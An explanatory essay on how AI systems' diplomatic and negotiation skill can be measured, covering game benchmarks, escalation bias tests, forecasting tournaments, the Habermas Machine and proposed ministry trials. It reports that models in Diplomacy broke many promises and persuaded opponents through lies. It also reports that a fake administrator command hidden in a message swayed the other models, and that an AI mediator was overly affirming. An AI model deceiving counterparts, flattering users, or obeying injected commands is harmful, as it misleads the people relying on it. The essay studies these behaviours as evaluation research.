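They also had an LLM judge check whether four models kept their promises. On average, the models broke between 35% and 51% of them. They mostly kept promises to stay out of the way, but broke 60 to 78% of promises to join an attack or support another player's units. Not all of these broken promises were deliberate. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the researchers report elsewhere that models often give invalid support orders, so a model could break a promise by writing an order incorrectly.

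The opponents are a further weakness. In a separate experiment, a model playing Turkey, with no allies, had to win over the other powers. Lies and apologies worked better than reasoned argument, and the largest shifts in allegiance came from a fake administrator's command hidden in the message, which would not fool a foreign minister. The score also depends on the instructions. One small model won three games out of ten with the standard prompt and nine out of ten with a prompt that urged it to attack.

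*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in the messages from about 4,000 games between people, including discussing moves, building rapport, apologising and reassuring. Players who used any of these tactics tended to gain more supply centres that game year. The correlations ranged from 0.13 for sharing personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves. Eventual winners used the tactics more often than losers, even when they held the same number of centres.

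Talkative players used more of every tactic, so it is hard to tell whether any single tactic helped. The researchers then had three fairly small models reply to human messages from 1,000 points in real games. The models differed from people most persistently in offering personal thoughts and reassurance. Training on messages from successful phases of play made the models more like humans, but Li and colleagues did not test whether it made them win more. Sounding like a good negotiator is *coherence* in Shanteau and Weiss's sense, and the game also makes correspondence easy to check.

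### From the exercise to the profession

A poor result in an exercise is easier to interpret than a good one. A model that accepts a deal worse than its fallback, or agrees to buy a site it can't use, is unlikely to do better when the facts are disputed and the other side can use military force. A good result doesn't establish that a model would also do well in a real negotiation, and researchers in the field are often careful not to claim that it does. *TradeWar* (2026), a test of AI agents in simulated trade talks, describes its scope as bounded and "non-predictive".

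The points table is the largest difference between these exercises and real diplomacy. In Hire Talent, the candidate is told how much each city and start date is worth. A delegation to real talks may have instructions that three ministries wrote and none of them likes, and citizens disagree about what the country should want. Much of a diplomat's work is finding out what the government at home would accept, and sometimes changing its mind. In an exercise, this is settled before the talks begin. Which demands are absolute is also fixed, whereas in real talks a demand that both sides called non-negotiable may be gone three months later.

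Using students as the human comparison is less of a problem than one might expect. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Uta Herbst and Sabine Schwarz, in which professional negotiators did not significantly outperform students with some training. Again, failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, but this result makes it less likely that professionals would have done much better than GPT-5 at selling a property. Ambassadors could still have a large advantage that such exercises can't reveal, because they may have spent years learning how a particular government makes decisions, which doesn't help them negotiate with a fictional recruiter.

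Similar scores in an exercise can also hide differences in conduct that would matter later. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes bargaining games in which groups of people and groups of language models achieved similar total gains. The models made cautious proposals that the others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. A government might prefer either style, depending on whether it needed this agreement or wanted to be taken seriously in the next negotiation.

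Most exercises don't penalize deceit. Suppose a lie earns ten extra points today, and a trusted negotiator earns four points more than a distrusted one in every later deal. If there is an 80% chance after each deal that the two sides will meet again, they can expect 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 more deals, so a negotiator who loses the other side's trust can expect to lose 16 points. The lie then raises the negotiator's expected total only if the chance of discovery is below 10/16, or about 63%. If the exercise ends after the first deal, the lie always raises the total, because there are no later deals in which to lose points.

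Defenders of exercises can reply that researchers can put the later deals back in. The board game Diplomacy already does this within a single game, because a player who betrays an ally early on still has to deal with that neighbour for the rest of the game. *TERMS-Bench* has a version in which a merchant makes a series of deals and carries money over from each to the next. Five of the seven models tested never went bankrupt, while GPT-4o mini did in half of its sessions. PieArena's reputation score is meant to capture the same concern without requiring further rounds.

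This reply is partly right, because repeated play does penalize carelessness and ill will without needing a judge. Carrying over money between rounds is not enough for this, since the merchant's suppliers must also remember being cheated. Even then, the threat of retaliation weakens as the last round approaches, and it doesn't deter lies that nobody discovers. The reputation score misses those lies too, because its judge knows no more than the person who was deceived.

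In real diplomacy, some lies are discovered years later, when an archive opens or an inspector visits. An exercise can imitate this in an afternoon. After the first deal, the organisers could show each participant the other side's private instructions, then let everyone choose a partner for a second case. They would have to conceal which partners were AI systems, and tell everybody at the start that the instructions would be revealed. The total points from both cases would then reflect some of what negotiators lose by deceiving others, and participants would choose partners knowing that their own points depended on the choice.

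## Judging real diplomacy

A signed agreement is the nearest thing to a score in real diplomacy, since anyone can see whether the parties signed one, but a signature doesn't show whether the agreement will keep the peace. In September 1938, Britain, France, Italy and Germany signed an agreement in Munich that gave Germany part of Czechoslovakia. Munich would count as a success if judged by signatures alone, but German troops were in Prague six months later, and Europe was at war within a year of the signing.

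Measuring how long the peace lasted would have corrected the record, but it wouldn't have settled whether the British negotiated badly. If they wanted a lasting peace, they failed. But some historians argue that Britain needed the extra year to rearm, in which case the agreement achieved something.

### Wars that never happen

Diplomats often try to prevent events such as wars, so when they succeed there is nothing to count. Suppose each of 100 crises has a 10% chance of ending in war, and a good mediator cuts this to 5%. On average, 95 crises then end peacefully, but 90 would have done so without the mediator. The mediator is responsible for about one in 19 of the peaceful endings, and nobody can tell which ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the mediator halves the risk, researchers would need about 430 crises with mediation and 430 without, which is more comparable crises than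 any mediator, human or AI, will ever see.

Historians can sometimes work out how close countries came to war, but governments may keep the necessary records secret for decades. In 1962 the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba after President Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. His officials hid that promise for years, so anyone who judged the crisis by public statements would have wrongly concluded that standing firm had been enough. A language model that learns from public documents has the same problem with recent negotiations, and so do outside raters who assess its advice.

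Researchers who build AI tools for negotiators face this problem too. Charlie Posniak works on MOVE 37, a project on AI in diplomacy at Harvard's Belfer Center. He said that defining success in talks with many parties is one of three core technical challenges, according to Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026).

### Why the better mediator can look worse

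Skilled mediators, like experienced therapists, may get the hardest cases. In this invented example, a senior and a junior mediator each handle 50 disputes, and the table shows how many each settles.

| | Senior mediator | Junior mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Easier disputes | 9 of 10 (90%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Harder disputes | 16 of 40 (40%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| All disputes | 25 of 50 (50%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |

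The senior mediator does better with both easier and harder disputes but has the worse overall record, because 40 of the senior's 50 disputes were hard. If half of each mediator's disputes had been hard, and their success rates with each kind had stayed the same, the senior would have settled 65% and the junior 47.5%.

An AI mediator would probably benefit from this distortion, since a cautious ministry would try it on easy disputes first. If it handled only easier disputes and settled 70% of them, it would have the best overall record of the three, even though both humans settled a larger share of the easier disputes.

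### How scholars measure mediation

Scholars of mediation judge success by whether the parties reached an agreement, whether they carried it out, how long it lasted, and sometimes whether they were satisfied with it. The Peace Accords Matrix at the University of Notre Dame, for example, tracks year by year which provisions of peace agreements the parties have put into practice.

The measures can rank the same mediators differently. Suppose one mediator gets agreements in 80 of 100 disputes and 48 of them last, while another gets 60 agreements in 100 disputes and 54 last. The second has more lasting agreements despite reaching fewer overall. The share of agreements that last is misleading on its own, because a mediator who settled just ten very easy disputes could score 100%. The fairest single measure is probably the share of all disputes, including those where talks failed, that end in a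 lasting agreement.

Kyle Beardsley's *Agreement without Peace?* (2008) found that these measures conflict. Mediation made agreement more likely in the short term, but its benefits tended to fade, especially when the mediator had applied heavy pressure. A powerful mediator can offer aid or threaten sanctions until both sides sign. Once the mediator turns to other matters, the parties may have no reason of their own to keep the agreement. Tests of AI mediators that end when the parties sign would miss this later decline.

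Difficult cases could produce a similar pattern even if mediators did nothing wrong. Scott Gartner and Jacob Bercovitch argued in *Overcoming Obstacles to Peace* (2006) that mediated settlements tend to be short-lived partly because mediators get the conflicts that are hardest to settle. To separate the mediator's effect from the conflict's difficulty, researchers compare conflicts that are similar in factors such as the number of deaths, the military balance and whether earlier talks failed. Some also model which conflicts attract a mediator. Ideally, they would use a factor that affects whether a mediator is available but has no other effect on the peace, but such factors are rare.

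These adjustments work only for difficulties researchers can measure. Two civil wars may look identical in a dataset even though one rebel commander has privately sworn never to disarm. If a foreign ministry knows this and sends its most experienced envoy to that war, the envoy will still look worse than a colleague sent to the easier one.

### Which policies models recommend

Since nobody can yet score an AI system's diplomacy as a whole, researchers measure parts of it. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) records which policies language models recommend. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the company Scale AI used 400 short scenarios, each with two or three possible responses. The scenarios were divided equally among the escalation of disputes, intervention abroad, cooperation, and alliances.

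In one scenario, a country has declared a border treaty void because it wants the natural resources in the disputed area. It can accept that the treaty settled the matter or send troops to occupy the area in the hope of negotiating a better border. The researchers put different pairs of countries into the same text, such as Germany and France or the United States and Mexico. The substitutions brought the total to 66,473 questions. The researchers averaged the answers within each scenario first, so that a scenario with a thousand pairs of countries would count no more than one with ten.

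CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* compared seven models and found that they differed most on escalation. When they had to choose between force and no force, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended force about 17% of the time and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models about 45%. On the other three subjects, the differences between models were not statistically significant. All the models mostly recommended cooperation. A later version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026), added DeepSeek V3, which was among the more escalatory models.

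The advice also depended on which country was asking. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smaller Llama recommended force to the United States and Britain in more than half of the two-option escalation scenarios, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. The pattern mostly held when Jensen and colleagues used only scenarios common to all five countries, so differences between the scenarios don't explain it. Some of the variation could still be reasonable, because the United States has military options that India lacks. A ministry would want to know about this tendency before asking a model for advice.

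But a preference for peace or force isn't evidence of diplomatic skill. A program that always chose the peaceful option would have the lowest possible escalation rate without reading the scenarios. Suppose force is the right answer in 20 of 100 scenarios. One adviser recommends force in exactly those 20, and another recommends it in 20 of the others. Both have an escalation rate of 20%, but the first is right every time and the second is right in only 60 cases. The benchmark doesn't measure a skilled adviser's ability to tell a threat that will deter an opponent from one that will provoke a war.

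Jensen and colleagues write that their scenarios have no objectively correct answers and that they are looking for biases. They also suggest giving the same scenarios to scholars and foreign policy professionals. Human answers would show whether a model is more hawkish than diplomats are, but if diplomats disagreed with it, somebody would still have to decide who was right. In WBHM's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*, Stefan Heumann, who studies technology and public policy in Berlin, considers the labels "escalate" and "de-escalate" far too simple. He gives the example of the Munich agreement, which people at the time saw as a step away from war.

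The choice of options also affects the result. Gemini often recommended using force when the only alternative was not using it, but when threatening force was a third option, it mostly chose that. Much of a diplomat's skill lies in thinking of options that aren't on the list. The two options in the border scenario leave out what most diplomats would suggest first, such as quiet talks, arbitration or a joint company to exploit the resources.

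The researchers tested most of the commercial models in December 2024, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems, though the method of swapping countries would work just as well on a new model.

### Forecasts

Some of a diplomat's judgments can later be checked against events. If an embassy reports that a government will probably fall before June, everyone will know by June whether it did. The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared AI systems with professional forecasters on such questions since 2024.

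Metaculus gives both sides the same questions, hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, and combines each team's forecasts into one. For a yes-or-no question, the difference between the teams is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

Suppose the bots give an event a 50% chance and the professionals give it 60%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.5/0.6), or about −18. If it doesn't, they score about 22, because they were less confident that it would. Forecasters who exaggerate their probabilities lose points on average, which gives them a reason to be honest.

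*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. That is roughly the difference between assigning the true outcome a probability of 60% and assigning it 59.8%. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in more than nine tournaments out of ten. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, which is about the difference between 60% and 49%.

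The summer result doesn't prove that the teams are equal, but the spring tournament suggests that any difference is modest. There, Metaculus found that the professionals led by 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Other comparisons show the same trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

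Professional forecasters are a demanding standard because organisers choose them for their forecasting, while ministries choose diplomats for other abilities. Tetlock's experts also had a poor record on long-term political events. The best bots therefore probably forecast better than most diplomats, at least on questions like these. However, the averages also cover business, technology and sport, including a spring question about how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. A separate score for elections and geopolitics would be more relevant to a ministry.

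Forecasting covers the reporting and early-warning part of a diplomat's work, such as estimating whether a coalition will survive or a ceasefire will hold until winter. A minister deciding whether to make an offer also needs to know what the other government will do with and without it. Alexander lists such conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI. They are also much harder to score, because only the forecast for the option the minister chooses can be checked.

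A good warning can even lower an adviser's score. If an adviser puts the probability of war at 70% and the ministry then prevents it, the adviser scores the same as someone whose 70% forecast was a false alarm. Diplomats also have to notice which questions need asking, but in forecasting tournaments the organisers write the questions.

### The Habermas Machine

Mediators also write texts that opposing sides can accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested whether an AI system could do this for British residents who disagreed about public policy (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, named the system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree.

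Each person in a small group, usually of five, writes a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system counts those predicted rankings as votes. The group ranks the leading statements and criticises the winner, and the system writes new versions that take the criticisms into account.

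To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The mediators were trained and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The AI's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements fairly summarised the opinions or included the minority view.

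The humans in the comparison were ordinary participants who had just learned the task, so the results don't show how the system compares with professional mediators. The system also had an advantage on this test, because the researchers had trained it on earlier participants' approval and then scored it on approval. That is less of a flaw here than it would be in therapy, because a mediator's text needs the parties' approval.

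Groups also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages for and against, so a group split four to one scores 60 points and a group split three to two scores 20. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, which is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every five groups. In 75 other groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not rise. Human mediators may have a similar effect to the AI, since groups also seemed to converge when the human mediators' statements won.

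Tessler and colleagues then repeated the procedure with 200 people representative of the British population. Agreement rose again. There was some evidence that opinions across groups shifted in a common direction on five of nine issues, including prisons and asylum, but there was no change on Brexit. This replication had no human mediators, so it supports the finding that groups converge but doesn't test the 56% result. It also came from the same team. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), emphasizes speed and scale more than beating humans, since the system writes in seconds what takes a person several minutes.

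Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg question what the approval means, arguing that participants, who knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements, may have trusted it because they thought it more objective than it was (summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*). People elsewhere may be less trusting. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans with less favourable results, although respondents were judging the idea of AI in public deliberation, not statements written by AI. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews the work of the philosopher Volpe, who objects that deliberation should not aim at consensus at all. This objection is serious for a citizens' assembly but weaker for peace talks, where the parties have come to get an agreement.

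Some differences between peace talks and the experiment are harder to overcome. The participants had nothing to lose by approving a statement about the voting age, and they didn't have to answer to an army or parliament at home. The system also chooses a text by something like an election, so it can select one that four people love and one hates. In peace talks, the fifth party could be a government with the power to veto that text. The researchers could change the voting rule to protect the most dissatisfied party, as was possible in an earlier version of the system, but the approval figures would then probably be lower.

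A text can also win approval by being vague. In 1967 the United Nations Security Council called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied" in that year's war, without saying whether it meant all of them. The wording made the resolution possible, and governments have argued about it ever since. Researchers could test for vagueness by asking each side separately what an approved text requires. If the answers conflict, the parties have agreed only on the words. Experienced diplomats sometimes choose vague wording deliberately, so researchers should consider the result when scoring a text but not automatically lower its score.

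*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project that used related methods with about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues, then a joint one. The project shows that such methods can be used during a war. But peacebuilders are unusually willing to look for common ground. There was also no similar process run by human mediators for comparison, so it is unknown how much the AI contributed.

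### What foreign ministries do with AI now

Diplomats mostly use AI for office work. Slunkin (2025), in *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, reports that they use it to draft speeches, summarise documents, translate and prepare briefings. Britain's Foreign Office has a tool that drafts replies to routine emails, such as those about lost passports, for officers to approve or edit. Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced an AI-generated spokesperson, Victoria Shi, in 2024 to deliver statements on consular matters. The American State Department has its own chatbot, StateChat, according to CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*.

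Slunkin, a former diplomat, expects negotiation to be the hardest part of the job for AI to take over. In *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*, Pérez-Hernández, also writing as a diplomat, thinks colleagues use AI too timidly. They paste in a draft resolution, ask for a summary and stop there. Pérez-Hernández wants AI agents that follow several committees at once and report without being asked, but considers political judgment and personal trust irreplaceable.

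In a more ambitious experiment, CSIS trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news reports of each side's position, to look for possible terms for ending the war in Ukraine. Gabriela Ramos, who led UNESCO's talks on the ethics of AI, told the MOVE 37 panel that the negotiators had to consider 193 countries' positions and process 55,000 comments. She would have liked AI to map the positions. People can check such a map against the comments fairly easily, so mapping is a better first use of AI than advising on what to concede.

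Governments seldom find out how well these tools work. Robyn Scott, who runs a training company for public servants, told the same panel that most public-sector pilots lack systematic evaluation. In Scott's survey of 5,000 public servants, more than 90% saw great potential in AI, but this shows enthusiasm for the tools rather than how well they perform.

### Tests closer to the job

The simplest realistic test is a blind review of diplomatic writing. In 2023 Nathaniel Fick, then an American ambassador for digital policy, tried an informal version. He had ChatGPT write talking points for a meeting in Spain, compared them with the State Department's, and found them "qualitatively close enough to be scary". This is an anecdote, because Fick knew which was which and judged a single set, but a ministry could easily repeat the comparison with hundreds of documents and reviewers who don't know the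 source.

The reviewers would judge style and usefulness, and the ministry could plant errors in a draft to test whether they are caught. Pérez-Hernández explains that in a diplomatic text "took note of" is neutral while "welcomed" implies endorsement. A ministry could give an AI and a desk officer the same draft, with one such phrase changed so that it contradicts their instructions, and record who catches it. It could also check cables against what later became known, such as whether a delegation held the position the cable described.

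To test advice, a ministry could have an AI and its own staff write separate recommendations on live cases, each with dated forecasts of what would follow, and seal them until the outcome is known. Using live cases prevents hindsight, whereas the outcome of a historical case may be in the model's training data. Reviewers should judge the reasoning before they learn the outcome, because otherwise they will tend to rate it more highly when the advice happened to work.

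The ministry will learn most from cases where the AI and the staff disagree, but it can follow only one recommendation in each. For minor decisions, it could toss a coin to choose between them. Suppose they disagree on one decision in five, and that in those cases the AI's advice would work out 70% of the time and the staff's 50%. The ministry would need about 180 disagreements, which means about 900 decisions, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible for requests to reschedule visits or for consular cases, but not for decisions about war. Published results from such tests are hard to find. Pérez-Hernández has called for pilots in low-stakes settings, and MOVE 37 plans to develop methods of evaluation.

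Mediation is easier to test because people have many small disputes. A court could randomly assign disputes between neighbours, or between landlords and tenants, to an AI or a professional mediator, so that both get a similar share of hard cases. It could then measure the share of all disputes in each group that ended in an agreement both sides were still honouring six months later. If human mediators achieve this in 70% of disputes and the court would accept a rate up to ten percentage points lower from the AI, it would need about 330 disputes in each group to test whether the AI meets that standard.

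The closest published experiment, *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), studied an earlier stage by comparing AI and human mediators who prepared people for a negotiation. Participants in the two groups gave their preparation broadly similar short-term ratings. But 36.6% of the AI's messages contained affirmation, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators', and users often called the AI too positive. After talking to the AI, participants rated the issues in dispute as slightly more important than before (+0.20), while those who talked to a human rated them as less important (−0.36). The researchers interpret this as a sign that the AI made people less flexible, and they rewrote its instructions to make it question people more.

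Their interpretation is plausible, though a person who discovers that one issue really matters may find it easier to give way on another. To find out whether the difference matters, researchers would have to see which group reached better agreements in the negotiation.

Even a large, successful trial with neighbours would be limited evidence of how well an AI would handle disputes between states. A judge can force a landlord to keep an agreement, but two governments often have to rely on each other's interests and fears to make one hold. An AI could be excellent at splitting a repair bill fairly and still be unable to predict whether a general will obey an order to withdraw.
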